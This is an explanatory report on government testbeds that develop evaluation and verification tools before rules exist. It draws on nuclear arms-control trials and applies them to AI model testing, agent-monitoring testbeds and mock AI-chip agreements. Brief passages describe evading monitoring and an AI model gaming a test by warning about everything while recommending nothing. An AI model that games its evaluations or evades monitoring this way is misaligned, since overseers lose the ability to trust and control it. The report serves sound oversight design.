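# Government testbeds for evaluating and monitoring AI systems before requirements are fixed

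## What a government testbed is and why one may come before the rules

A government testbed is a facility, run or funded by a state, where engineers repeatedly try out tools and systems under controlled conditions, on equipment that is real or close to it. Many serve ordinary industrial research. *Research Testbeds*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a metal 3D printer that the institute built because industrial machines gave researchers too little control over the laser. Others serve arms control. *Verification Technologies* (1991), a report to Congress by its Office of Technology Assessment, describes a mock-up of a Soviet missile launcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Staff could load it with dummy warheads that resembled real ones in shape, density and radiation, and several laboratories could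 try their detectors on it. The United States and the Soviet Union had not yet signed START, their treaty on long-range nuclear missiles, so there was no settled rule for the detectors to meet.

More recently, *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) proposed a federal testbed for the AI systems that US agencies buy. It describes a testbed in general as a facility where expert staff rigorously evaluate one type of technology with a variety of tools and methods.

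A restaurant can illustrate the main terms. A *testbed* is like a test kitchen, where cooks make a dish twenty times and change the oven or the recipe before it goes on the menu. A *requirement* is a binding statement of what a system, a developer or a state must do or show, such as a hygiene rule that chicken must reach a certain temperature at its centre. *Evaluation* means measuring what a system can do or tends to do, as when a cook times how long an oven takes to heat up. *Verification* means checking a specific claim against evidence without relying on the word of whoever makes it, as when an inspector measures the chicken's temperature herself instead of trusting the cook's logbook. *Monitoring* means observing a system continuously or repeatedly while it is in use, as when a thermometer records the temperature of the cold store overnight.

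Engineers also use "verification" to mean checking a product against its specification, which a firm can do alone on its own premises. In arms control, and in the parts of AI oversight that borrow from it, the word implies a second party with some reason to doubt the first.

Acceptance tests, benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes resemble testbeds but differ from them. In an acceptance test, the buyer and seller have already agreed on the requirement. For example, a restaurant orders an oven that holds 250 degrees and pays once the oven does so. In a testbed, people may not yet know whether 250 is the right figure or whether they can trust the thermometer, and a failed trial is often the most useful result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, given unchanged to every system so that the scores are comparable. Testbed staff may run benchmarks, but they can also drop a task if they find that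 it measures the wrong thing. A regulatory sandbox, such as those the EU's AI Act provides for, is a supervised trial of a product under existing law. The regulator in a sandbox studies the product, whereas testbed staff are often testing the measuring instrument itself.

SoS-VO's *Testbeds for Security Experimentation* cites Paul Fortier and Howard Michel's definition of a testbed as a stand-in for a complete system that does not exist yet. On their account, experiments on the testbed give a better understanding of what the system will have to do. Such experiments can therefore help determine requirements as well as start from them. Not every testbed has this purpose. NITRD's *AI R&D Testbed Inventory*, a catalogue from the programme that coordinates US federal computing research, lists 40 federally funded testbeds relevant to AI research, and the uses it gives for them (benchmarking, reproducing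 results, building research communities) do not depend on a future rule.

### The timing problem

A government that writes a rule before the measurement tools exist may require something nobody can measure, but if it waits for the rule before starting on the tools, it may get them years late. The US government had both problems in its missile negotiations with the Soviet Union, and the Office of Technology Assessment reconstructed the timeline.

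For decades the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors onto its territory, and American agencies came to see on-site inspection as hopeless and paid for little outside research into it. Talks on the Intermediate Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, began in 1980, collapsed in 1983 and resumed in 1985. In late 1983, Sandia National Laboratories began to study how inspectors might watch the perimeter and gates of a missile site. It did not concentrate on a particular design until late 1986, when it received three months to build a full-scale demonstration. The Soviets agreed to inspections in 1986 and 1987, and the two governments signed the treaty in December 1987. It provided for a radiation detector to help inspectors tell the banned SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one, but the United States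 had not finished developing the detector. Sandia led a twelve-month effort to complete it, and the two sides did not sign the detailed inspection procedures until December 1989.

Late engineering was not the only cause of the delay in the INF case. The Soviet Union and the American export-control authorities both had to approve the device. Negotiations over such specifications were often slow, and a better-prepared laboratory could not have sped them up. The Office of Technology Assessment also judged that the laboratories had apparently responded well to the sudden demand, which it credited to existing technology and modest long-term investment by the Department of Energy.

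START went much the same way. American negotiators wanted to tag mobile missiles so that inspectors could tell legal ones from illegal ones. The chosen tag was a patch of clear plastic full of reflective flakes, painted onto the missile. The flakes settled at random, and an inspector could record the pattern of light they reflected and compare it with a later reading. The United States was not ready to show the tag to the Soviets until December 1989, well into the talks. Even then, researchers had worked mainly on the tag and its reader, and much less on how inspectors would use tags systematically to get the information they wanted. Rehearsing a whole inspection would probably have exposed that gap sooner.

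The late start also had a political cause. The United States had once officially favored a complete ban on both sides' mobile intercontinental missiles at START, and under a complete ban nobody needs to tell a legal missile from an illegal one. Officials wanted even long-term research to stay consistent with current policy so that it would not undercut their arguments in the negotiations. The Office of Technology Assessment understood this concern but pointed out that positions change, sometimes quickly, and that a government with contingency plans can then make better-informed choices.

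A 1990 executive branch report, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, sorted the work into three periods by how soon a tool is needed. If the need arises within 12 months, engineers can only adapt existing technology. With 12 to 36 months, they can modify research that is nearly complete, aiming at plausible outcomes of talks in progress. They need 3 to 10 years to investigate new concepts, and that far ahead they usually have no specific treaty to aim at. So a tool that is ready soon after a rule is set has to rest on work begun before anyone knew the rule.

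Thirty years later, the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), an interim report by a committee of outside experts, similarly found that the technology behind arms control agreements "often requires long lead-times". The federal office that pays for the earliest research therefore has to plan capabilities well before any formal requirement exists. Its planning documents covered the next six years. The committee doubted that this was enough and wanted a regular process for planning 10 to 20 years ahead, partly because such research outlasts presidents and their policies.

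*Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes an estimate that the most intrusive methods for inspecting warheads might need another 5 to 10 years of development. The estimate came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American warhead stockpile and develops tools for checking treaties. These methods send neutrons or X-rays into a warhead to learn what it is made of and how its parts are arranged, and NNSA had not yet chosen specific devices. NNSA officials told GAO that they could not bring a tool to full readiness until a negotiation had defined how inspectors would use it. They could still rehearse beforehand, and in 2021 the laboratories tried their simplest tools, mostly detectors and seals of the kind already in use, in treaty-like scenarios. The laboratories concluded that these tools were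 ready for a likely successor to New START, the treaty then in force.

The tools also affect which rules people propose. Before a negotiation, American planners decide which limits would serve the country and then design a way to verify them. They may drop a limit they cannot verify. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore concluded that a new monitoring technique can let planners consider a new kind of limit.

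When Huang wrote in 2022, AI also lacked standardised metrics for whether a system was robust, meaning that it performs as intended in new conditions, or secure against attack. She cites medical software for detecting collapsed lungs that was highly accurate at one clinical site but did worse at a second, where the patients were different. Judged on the first site's results, the software would have met a rule that simply required high accuracy. Huang proposed that a mixed team of specialists decide how to evaluate each model, instead of applying one uniform test. The team would then write a report card with the method, the reasons for choosing it, the results, the likely ways of failing and advice on monitoring after deployment. The proposal had not been tried, and with case-by-case testing, one agency's report card may not be comparable with another's. But it describes a way to start testing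 before anyone has agreed on standard metrics.

### What a government can bring

Companies and universities could build test facilities too, and for most technologies they do. The argument for a public facility is that a government can get things that private bodies often cannot.

The clearest reason for a government to run a testbed is that some tests require secret data or restricted materials. The radiation from a real warhead carries information about its design, and universities cannot readily obtain plutonium. The test beds that the National Academies list include one for plutonium processing in Idaho, one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee for studying the traces left by a working reactor and a radiochemical plant, and several at the nuclear security site in Nevada, where the government has also tried out warhead monitoring elsewhere in the state. Other federal agencies use these test beds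 free of charge, whereas testing at an operating plant can be prohibitively expensive because of its safety procedures. Even a nuclear power does not own every facility it needs. The last American-owned uranium enrichment plant in the United States shut in 2013, and developers tested a new enrichment monitor at URENCO plants in New Mexico and the Netherlands.

Governments also employ people who know how a state would hide a weapon or break into a network. These people can form a red team, a group that attacks a system or safeguard as a real adversary would, but governments don't always use them this way. In 2014 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended a standing red team as part of a national testing capability for nuclear monitoring. Seven years later the National Academies were still recommending that NNSA consider whether red-teaming would make its test beds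 more effective.

A government's neutrality between competitors is also useful. When several agencies test their instruments together on the same target, they get a common baseline and have less reason to dispute whose test was fair. The same would hold for rival firms. But a government that favours no competitor may still care about the outcome. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the Department of Energy, a candidate to lead verification research, also had an interest in testing and producing warheads that might appear to conflict with arms control. Huang's plan raises a similar concern because it would draw some of the testbed's experts from a federal centre whose mission is to speed up the government's adoption of AI.

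Warhead detectors are also hard to fund. Almost no one except treaty inspectors wants one, so no market will pay for them, and public money is erratic. By GAO's figures, NNSA's office for early research spent $9.1 million on projects to verify nuclear arms control in fiscal year 2018, $1.1 million in 2019, nothing in 2020 and $18.3 million in 2022. The budget for test beds, by contrast, rose by half between 2017 and 2020, from $61 million to $91 million, according to the National Academies. But nearly all of those test beds served to detect secret weapons programmes or nuclear tests, and one devoted to arms control was still only under discussion.

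### The risk of backing the wrong tool

One objection is that people who build before the rules exist are guessing, and may guess badly. A 2017 audit of 91 NNSA projects in this field, cited by the National Academies, seems to support this. Users accepted 33 of the resulting technologies and put 17 into service, fewer than one for every five projects. Among the reasons were that some technologies were immature, had no identified user, or met a future need instead of an existing requirement.

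That last reason makes the count hard to interpret, because a tool built before the rules will probably look unused until they are in place. Some of the unused technologies may have been sensible precautions and others a waste, and the totals do not separate them. Poor engineering does not seem to have been the main problem. NNSA's research office expects a fifth of its projects to miss their technical goals, yet in 2019 its early projects on detecting weapons programmes met theirs 94 per cent of the time. The committee suspected that the office was taking too few risks, and noted that a project can meet its technical goals without finding a user.

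People on the policy side had complained about this long before. One participant in the INF and START work told the Office of Technology Assessment that some of the laboratories' studies had been "built in a vacuum", and that they often repeated existing work or proposed things officials already knew to be non-starters. The office answered that researchers would produce more relevant work if they could learn in advance what constraints their tools would face. That seems right, but some constraints come from the other party to a treaty. People GAO interviewed described Russia as historically averse to verification technology. Joint work between American and Russian laboratories once eased that reluctance, but nearly all of that work has stopped. If one party develops an instrument alone, the other may refuse to allow it at its sites.

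The objection is strongest against building a finished device for one predicted treaty, because the device may be of little use if the terms turn out differently. Seals, tags, radiation detectors and realistic places to test them are useful under many possible treaties, and staff who learn to run the trials keep their skills whichever treaty is adopted. A government that has to spend before it knows the rule therefore has a better case for funding the facility and general-purpose instruments than for funding any particular device.

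There are three kinds of AI testbed. In a testbed for models, testers give an AI model tasks and attack its safeguards to find out what it can do and how it fails. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test advanced models. A testbed for computing clusters is for trying out ways to establish what a large collection of AI chips is doing, for example from its power draw or network traffic, without exposing the owner's secrets. In a testbed for agent monitoring, AI systems that act on their own, by running software or sending messages, work in a realistic but closed environment while engineers find out whether monitoring tools catch forbidden actions.

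## How the build-and-test cycle works: trials of nuclear monitoring

Testbed staff work in build-and-test cycles. In each cycle, they choose a situation that a future rule might have to cover, build or borrow realistic equipment, join their tools into one system, run a trial, record what failed and repair it before starting again. A failure may lead them to change the tool, or it may show that the test was unfair. If they find that they were pursuing the wrong goal, they rewrite the *working requirement*, a provisional, testable statement that guides the trials until someone sets a binding one.

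US national laboratories used this cycle at the Chain of Custody Test Bed in Nevada to study how foreign inspectors could track individual nuclear warheads from place to place under a possible future treaty. New START, then in force between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, but did not limit warheads in storage, in transit or under repair. Sandia Lab News' *Arms control research explores solutions for treaty after New START* reports that the researchers thought a later treaty might cover those too and count warheads one by one.

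The United States already tracks its own warheads, but a treaty partner would want evidence it could trust and would have to get it without learning how the warheads work. Sandia's newspaper compares this to handing over a fingerprint but not an entire DNA profile.

### Choosing a scenario

When no treaty exists, the organizers of a trial have to invent a scenario that sets who inspects whom, what the imagined treaty limits, what the inspectors may look at and which violations they should be able to notice. For an exercise in 2010 and 2011, American and British staff also invented two countries, Tachonia (the United States) and Avalonia (the United Kingdom). *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two countries first negotiated which measuring and tracking equipment the inspectors could bring, then negotiated the procedures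 for using it. The developers of the START missile tag had largely neglected such procedures.

Chen, Dale and colleagues at four US laboratories did the same job on paper. *Developing a System Evaluation Methodology for a Warhead Monitoring System* assumes a treaty that limits all warheads and studies how inspectors would monitor the ones that are not deployed. For simplicity, it also assumes that there is only one type of warhead and that each is in a container. The inspectors have to confirm that the declared number of items is right, that the items are warheads, and that a warhead due for dismantlement is genuine and gets dismantled.

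"Confidence in a declaration" is hard to measure, so Chen and colleagues instead asked how long inspectors take to notice that a declaration is wrong and how long they take to establish how wrong it is. They then listed ways a declaration could be wrong. For example, a site might hold extra warheads, or some warheads might never be there when inspectors visit.

This first step produces a list of things to try and a way to score them. It often goes wrong because people leave something out. Chen and colleagues excluded secret sites because they thought other methods, such as satellites and intelligence, would be better at finding them. That is sensible, but a monitoring system could then get a perfect score in their scenario while the other country kept a stockpile at a secret site.

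The Nevada team also focused on warheads that were not deployed, from when they entered the monitoring system until just before dismantlement. *Chain of Custody Backbone System Evaluation Experiments* (DeLand, Griego and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments meant to test whether the system could track warheads as they moved between buildings and between sites, whether several kinds of sensor together would give more confidence than one, and whether the system could detect and respond to selected failures and acts of tampering.

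### Building the site and joining the tools

The laboratories used two places at the Nevada National Security Site. One was a tunnel with mock storage and maintenance areas. The other had a mock staging bunker and a tall work hall, called a high bay, where staff imitated the routine work of checking warheads and extending their service life.

In place of warheads, the project used mock weapons in the containers that normally hold real ones. The containers were hard to get. Regina Griego, the project's lead systems engineer, said her team and the contractor who ran the site "had to be scavengers" to collect equipment representing everything in the active stockpile. They needed that variety because a 1990s programme had worked out monitoring for only one type of weapon.

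Realistic equipment can reveal failures that tools would also have in use, but a mock-up has only the features that somebody thought to copy. The Nevada staff used small sealed radiation sources to trigger some of the sensors. Such a source can show that a sensor reacts and that its signal reaches the computer, but not that a detector would tell a real warhead from a good fake.

Sandia then built the communications and software that collected, stored and displayed data from all the sensors, which the team called the backbone. In the 2012 fiscal year it put together a first system from fairly mature technology. The system monitored the rooms with commercial motion sensors, door switches and cameras, and the weapons with item monitors, small devices fixed to their containers. Justin Fernandez, the test director, designed the attachments so that neither side could remove a monitor without the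 other knowing. Two other national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, brought their own monitors, which the backbone also had to accept.

Integration produces a single record in which the sensors' readings can be checked against each other. If a door switch registers that a door opened, a camera can show who went in and an item monitor can show whether they touched a container. Integration may also reveal that a tool that worked well in its own laboratory doesn't fit with the other tools.

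### The trial and the repairs

The field experiment lasted four days. Staff moved the mock weapons through storage, maintenance and transport, as they would with a real stockpile, while the monitors sent data to the backbone. The experiment produced about 4,000 recorded events, such as attaching a monitor to a container, checking an item in or out of a monitored area, or driving it to another building.

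The most instructive failure was that the sensors' clocks disagreed. They differed by only tenths of a second, but Mike Coram, who led the software team, said that even this made it very difficult to work out what had happened. Suppose an item monitor records that a container moved at 10:00:00.2, and the switch on the storeroom door records an opening at 10:00:00.4. Perhaps the container moved before anyone could have entered, which would be alarming, or perhaps one clock is slow. With about a thousand events a day, an inspector would often face this kind of ambiguity, and a cheat could use it to hide a real violation. The team fixed the problem by building in more synchronisation. Testing each sensor alone would probably not have revealed it, because a slightly slow clock causes trouble only when its records are compared with those from another clock.

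The equipment also had to work in temperatures of 120 degrees Fahrenheit (about 49 degrees Celsius) and in snow, rain and lightning.

To record a failure properly, the staff need to know what really happened so that they can compare it with the instrument readings. The team knew this because Fernandez planned and oversaw every movement of the mock weapons. Chen and colleagues get the same knowledge from a computer simulation, which produces a true history of every warhead, along with declarations by the host country and inspection reports. Analysts can then check how much of the true history an inspector would have recovered.

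Their method also raises the difficulty in stages. First they assume perfect instruments, then instruments that give some false alarms, and finally a country whose staff make honest mistakes in paperwork and handling. A tool that detects every discrepancy under the first assumption may be useless under the last, because inspectors would spend their time chasing clerical errors. The remedy may then be a new procedure rather than a better instrument. New START inspectors, for instance, could use a radiation detector to confirm that a covered object was not a warhead, which helped clear up some apparent discrepancies on the spot.

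After the repairs, the engineers repeat the trial. A common weakness at this stage is that they may have no agreed way to tell whether the new version is better than the old one or a rival laboratory's. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, complain that nuclear arms control has no equivalent of "miles per gallon". Researchers have demonstrated seals, tags and radiation detectors in testbeds, but an outsider still cannot easily judge which of two competing designs is better.

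The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, judges a method by whether it can detect the loss of enough material for one bomb before anyone could turn that material into a weapon. People dispute the exact thresholds, but they at least agree on which quantities to measure.

### What the Nevada result covers

According to Sandia's newspaper, after the team had applied lessons from several rounds of evaluation to the system, mock inspectors could track mock weapons through multiple facilities. They could also reliably detect simple attempts to divert a weapon or tamper with the monitoring system. DeLand and colleagues also limit the claim, reporting that the system reliably detected "selected" attempts.

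The laboratories that built the system also chose the attempts to defeat it, which limits what the results show. The results show that the parts worked together in a tunnel and in bad weather and that the system would have detected a crude theft, but not that it would hold up against a skilled state. Such a state could study the system for years, look for a gap between two sensors and try its method on a copy at home.

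Chen and colleagues explain why that calls for a different kind of analysis. Ordinary statistics can show how often inspectors will catch honest mistakes, because those are more or less random, but a cheating government knows the inspectors' rules and plans around them.

In an example in their paper, inspectors may make twelve inspections a year and visit at least 30 per cent of the monitored areas each time. Suppose they make all twelve at one site and choose the areas at random. If an illegal warhead stays where it is, they have a nearly 99 per cent chance of entering its area at least once during the year. But if the host gets enough warning to move the warhead off the site before every visit, they have no chance at all. The rule is the same in both cases, so the 99 per cent figure is a poor guide to the chance of catching a determined cheat. Chen and colleagues therefore use game theory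 to work out the best strategy for each side given what the other might do.

The experiment also lacked a real treaty partner. Russian inspectors would have asked how they could know that American engineers had not rigged the sensors, and American security officers would have asked what else the sensors might pick up. In a purely American trial, the participants can prepare for these questions, but they cannot find out which answers the other side would accept.

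### End-to-End and the expiry of New START

The Chain of Custody experiments covered the middle of a warhead's life. A second project, End-to-End, was meant to add the beginning and end by confirming that an object is a real warhead when it enters the system and, later, that it has been dismantled. Sandia National Laboratories' poster on the project, *End to End Warhead Monitoring* (2013), quotes NNSA's aim of having the capabilities for full field demonstrations by 2016. Los Alamos joined the three laboratories already involved, and the four planned a large-scale demonstration for 2018.

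The first of these ends is especially hard. A treaty would have to define what counts as a warhead, and inspectors would need a measurement that accepts real ones and rejects everything else. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with invented figures for a detector adjusted to accept 99 per cent of real warheads. After an hour of measuring, it also wrongly accepts one kind of test object 77 per cent of the time. A second hour cuts that error to 4 per cent, but with another kind of object the error falls only from 92 to 79 per cent. Real instruments would also differ in how sensitive they are to details such as a warhead sitting slightly off-centre in its container.

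Public sources do not establish whether the 2018 demonstration took place or, if it did, what it involved or found. The Department of Energy's *FY 2020 Congressional Budget Justification* (2019) describes testbeds for monitoring reactors and for detecting small underground explosions in its account of detection research, but does not mention End-to-End by name. In 2021 the National Academies found that methods for confirming warheads were still immature and recommended that NNSA set up a national testbed for them, which suggests that End-to-End had not produced mature methods.

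Russia suspended its implementation of New START, the treaty that this work was supposed to follow, in February 2023. In September 2025 it proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, but without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The United States never formally answered, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

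No treaty between the United States and Russia has used the Chain of Custody tools, because New START did not cover the warheads they were built to track and nothing has replaced it. Griego, who led the project's engineering and so is not a neutral judge, said that its results became the foundation for a large part of NNSA's research on arms control technology. Whether they will help negotiators is unknown, and the prospects have worsened. The Federation of American Scientists reports funding cuts at NNSA's nonproliferation office and at the State Department, which leave the government less able to carry out a new agreement.

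### Trials that did reach a treaty

Earlier American work on nuclear tests had more effect, and the cases differ in how much cooperation they needed from the other side. Project Vela, which the United States began in 1959 to develop ways of detecting nuclear explosions, needed almost none. *Verification of Nuclear Arms Reductions* (Pregenzer and Dreicer, 2009) describes what the laboratories built to detect explosions in the atmosphere: optical satellite sensors for the flash, other satellite sensors for the electromagnetic pulse, and ground detectors for radioactive material.

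The first pair of Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963. Two months earlier, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after failing to agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need. The satellites came too late to influence the treaty's text, but they provided a way to check compliance without entering Soviet territory.

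Underground tests were harder to judge from a distance. A 1974 treaty limited them to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, partly because it doubted it could measure Soviet explosions well enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries tested their measuring methods at each other's test sites.

Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August. One team lowered its own cables into a shaft 36 feet from the one that held an American nuclear device, to measure the explosion from close by. Another set up instruments on the California-Nevada border to record the shock waves from further away. The Americans detonated the device on 17 August, and the Soviet Union held a matching test on its own territory in September. In 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that provided for close and distant measurements, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December.

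The experiment deserves only part of the credit, since the chief American negotiator was already in talks with the Soviets on nuclear testing and relations between the two countries were improving. But unlike the Nevada warhead trials, it let each government see its own equipment working at the other's test site and learn what it was like to have foreign scientists that close to a nuclear device.

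Joint trials can be useful long before a treaty is near. In 1976, countries formed the Group of Scientific Experts, a group of seismologists, to design a worldwide monitoring system for a future ban on all nuclear tests. The treaty did not open for signature until 1996. In the meantime, the experts coordinated research in their own countries and ran trials of how to exchange and analyse the data. Pregenzer and Dreicer credit this hands-on experience with supporting the treaty's text on verification, and Bonin and colleagues call the group's work foundational for the monitoring system. Although the treaty has never entered into force, the system operates and has gathered data on nuclear tests around the world.

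These authors all worked at the laboratories that do such research, so they may be inclined to praise it. Cooperation was also easier on seismology than on warheads, since a country can share an earthquake record without revealing a weapon design. Even so, these cases suggest that it helps to bring the future parties into the trials early.

### What slows the trials

A build-and-test cycle is useful only if engineers can repeat it, and in nuclear work each repetition is expensive. The National Academies found that developers often get stuck between a promising prototype and a tool that inspectors can use. It attributes this to classification, limited access to facilities, safety procedures and a shortage of suitable facilities and materials, which together often make the work "complicated, slow, and expensive".

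Classification limits who may see a failure and help explain it. Access and safety rules limit how often a team can try a repair. Scarce materials force teams to use substitutes, so nobody can be sure how a tool will behave with the real material. Joint American and British research has greatly improved the detection of plutonium passing through a doorway. A complete system would also have to detect highly enriched uranium and high explosives, and the National Academies found that nobody yet had such a system.

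Organisational gaps add to the delay. The Defense Department knows how its forces store and move warheads, while NNSA develops the tools for monitoring them. The National Academies saw no formal channel between the people in the two organisations who would need to talk. The Academies wanted future users to join projects while the technology was at an early stage, even if the requirements were uncertain, and to give more specific requirements as it matured.

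The National Academies recommended a testbed for warhead verification to remove some of these obstacles. Universities, companies and foreign partners could have used it to work safely with real and substitute materials, and red teams would have tried to defeat the tools. But governments are least willing to show foreigners the materials that would make the tests realistic.

Politics can stop a build-and-test cycle even when the technical work is going well. In the 2000s, Russian military nuclear experts tested a warhead monitoring system at a model site in St Petersburg with a storage magazine, railway wagons, a truck and a central monitoring station. They tested it in storage in April 2005 and in transport in June 2007. The next step was to test the whole chain in March 2009, but the work was terminated in December 2008.

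## How working requirements are written, revised and fixed

Most working requirements start out too vague to test. Suppose a regulator asks a government testbed whether "this model is robust enough to advise grid operators", the control-room staff who keep electricity flowing across a region. Huang defines robustness as performing as intended in new conditions, but this helps only a little because the regulator has not said which new conditions matter, what good advice looks like or how often the model may be wrong. Two competent teams could therefore test different things on the same model and reach opposite answers, each correct for what it tested.

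To avoid this, testbed staff can write the requirement in five parts:

- The *claim* is what the system should do, and for whom.
- The *quantity measured* is the number that staff will take from the trials, such as a share of correct answers.
- The *conditions* are the situations, equipment and people in the trials.
- The *threshold* is the value that the quantity has to reach.
- The *definition of failure* is what has to happen in a single trial for staff to record it as failed. Two observers of the same trial should agree on it.

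A kitchen's rule for chicken has the same parts. The claim is that the chicken is safe to eat, and the quantity is the temperature at its centre. The condition is that the cook measures it as the chicken leaves the oven. The threshold might be 74 degrees, and any piece below that fails.

### A worked example with invented results

Every power line has a maximum load. When a storm brings one down, its load shifts to the neighbouring lines, and operators may have only minutes to rearrange the flow before another line overloads. The model in this example uses data from the grid's sensors to recommend an action, such as lowering output at one power station and raising it at another. An operator decides whether to follow the advice. The testbed has a grid simulator, so staff can see what each action would lead to. The model, the trials and all the numbers are invented.

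| Part | First version | After the first trial | After the second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model recommends the right action after a line fails | The model's advice is safe after a line fails, even with a faulty sensor | Operators who use the model act safely after a line fails, even with a faulty sensor |
| Quantity measured | Share of recommendations that match the choice of three experienced operators | Share of recommendations that would do harm if someone followed them | Share of sessions that fail |
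| Conditions | 200 simulated line failures, all sensors working | 200 simulated line failures, one frozen sensor in half of them | Working operators at the simulator, line failures the developer has not seen, one frozen sensor in every session |
| Threshold | At least 95% | At most 1% | Below 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Definition of failure | The model disagrees with the three operators | A line overloads or customers lose power within 30 simulated minutes | The same harm follows from the operator's decision, or the model recommends nothing within two minutes |

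In the first trial, the model matched the three operators in 184 of 200 cases, or 92 per cent, and so missed the threshold. Staff then ran the other 16 recommendations in the simulator. Thirteen were workable alternatives that did no harm, and three overloaded another line. The first version of the requirement had counted a harmless disagreement the same as one that could start a blackout. An engineer also noticed that every sensor in the trial had worked, whereas real sensors sometimes freeze and keep reporting an old value.

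So staff measured harm instead of agreement, and they froze one sensor in half of the new cases. They took the threshold of 1 per cent from the operators' record in past exercises. Staff can check whether a change like this favours the developer by rescoring the old results under the new version. Here the failures in the first trial fall from 16 to three, but three in 200 is 1.5 per cent, so the model would still have failed.

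In the second trial, the model gave harmful advice in nine of the 100 cases with a frozen sensor and in none of the 100 cases with working sensors. The overall rate was 4.5 per cent, but this depends heavily on the mix of cases that staff chose. If they had frozen a sensor in only ten of the 200 cases, they would have expected about one case of harmful advice, or 0.5 per cent, and the same model would probably have passed.

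Staff also showed the nine harmful recommendations to working operators, who rejected five and followed four. The regulator had asked about a model that advises people, but until then nobody had tested it with people, so the new version puts an operator in every session. The developer also changed the model so that it can warn the operator about a suspicious reading. A model could then avoid giving harmful advice by warning about everything and recommending nothing, so staff counted making no recommendation as a failure.

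Even this version doesn't measure whether the model helps, because good operators might act just as safely without it. To find out, staff would also need to run sessions without the model.

### What official guidance covers

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a possible international standard. In it, NIST acknowledges that people often struggle to turn objectives for high-level AI tasks into something measurable, and that some objectives cannot become testable criteria.

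The outline uses "verification" as engineers do, to mean checking whether a product meets its specification. It contrasts this with *validation*, which checks whether the product meets the needs of a particular user. A model that agreed with the three operators 95 per cent of the time would have passed verification against the first grid requirement, but it could still have failed validation in a control room with a frozen sensor.

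NIST also says that one party can rarely write a good requirement alone, because developers often don't know how customers will use the model and users lack the developers' technical insight. When an objective is hard to measure, evaluators can sometimes keep it as a broad concept and judge it with social science methods, such as interviews. NIST warns that these methods are usually less precise and may be more subjective.

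The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government teams that test military AI during development. Military testers have long worked with the people who write requirements to make sure each requirement is testable. For AI, the department also wants testers to check that they can put together a workable test programme, since a requirement can be testable in principle and still need more trials than is practical to run.

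The department considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input, and developers change the systems so quickly that results for one version may not apply to the next. The department's main advice is to involve testers from the start of development. The guidebook is a first edition, and the department left the newer problems of testing generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, for later editions.

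NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft procedure for designing an evaluation around an organisation's objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An AI system goes through several "Events", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the grid model, one event might use frozen sensors and another might add operators.

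The risk consultant Marks (2026) describes the procedure's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. An organisation states its objectives, decides what to measure and how, runs the tests, and then interprets and questions the results. The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. That makes it useful for writing working requirements, but a regulator who adopted it would still have to choose the thresholds.

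NIST asked for comments on the draft by 6 October 2026, including on whether its definitions were sound and which kinds of testing the framework did not cover well. By early December it appeared to have published neither a final version nor the comments, and there was no sign of an extension. The TEVV-Athlon is therefore still a draft, and nobody has to follow it.

A final version may have a different name. An executive order has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) already uses the new term. It announces a November draft on measuring how much a model adds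 to what its user could do alone, and that draft belongs to a differently numbered series.

### Choosing targets before the rule exists

The regulator in the grid example had a question to answer. Often staff need a way to choose targets before they know which question the eventual rule will address.

Testbed staff can write several rival requirements and test against all of them. For example, a regulator might let the grid model only advise, or let it act on its own within limits. Staff can draft a requirement for each case and record enough in every session to score the model against both. This costs more than testing against one requirement, but much less than starting again after the regulator decides. The developer will be tempted to quote only the requirement its model passed, so staff should write all the requirements before the trial and publish all the results.

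Another way is to act out the rule in a *mock agreement*, where participants pretend that they have signed a contract or treaty, try to carry it out and try to cheat. The American and British staff who played Tachonia and Avalonia did something similar for warhead inspections. In a 2026 report, the think tank IFP proposes mock agreements about how companies or countries use their AI chips, under a proposed consortium of government and industry.

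The organisers would first ask AI companies and governments what kinds of agreement they might one day want. Teams from companies or national institutes such as UK AISI would submit designs for verification systems, and judges would review the designs on paper for weaknesses and choose the best ones. Each chosen team would get a small cluster of AI chips, drawing less than a megawatt, and would run real AI work on it. The teams would then work under a series of mock agreements about how they may use their clusters. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement without anyone noticing, or for proving that another team had broken one.

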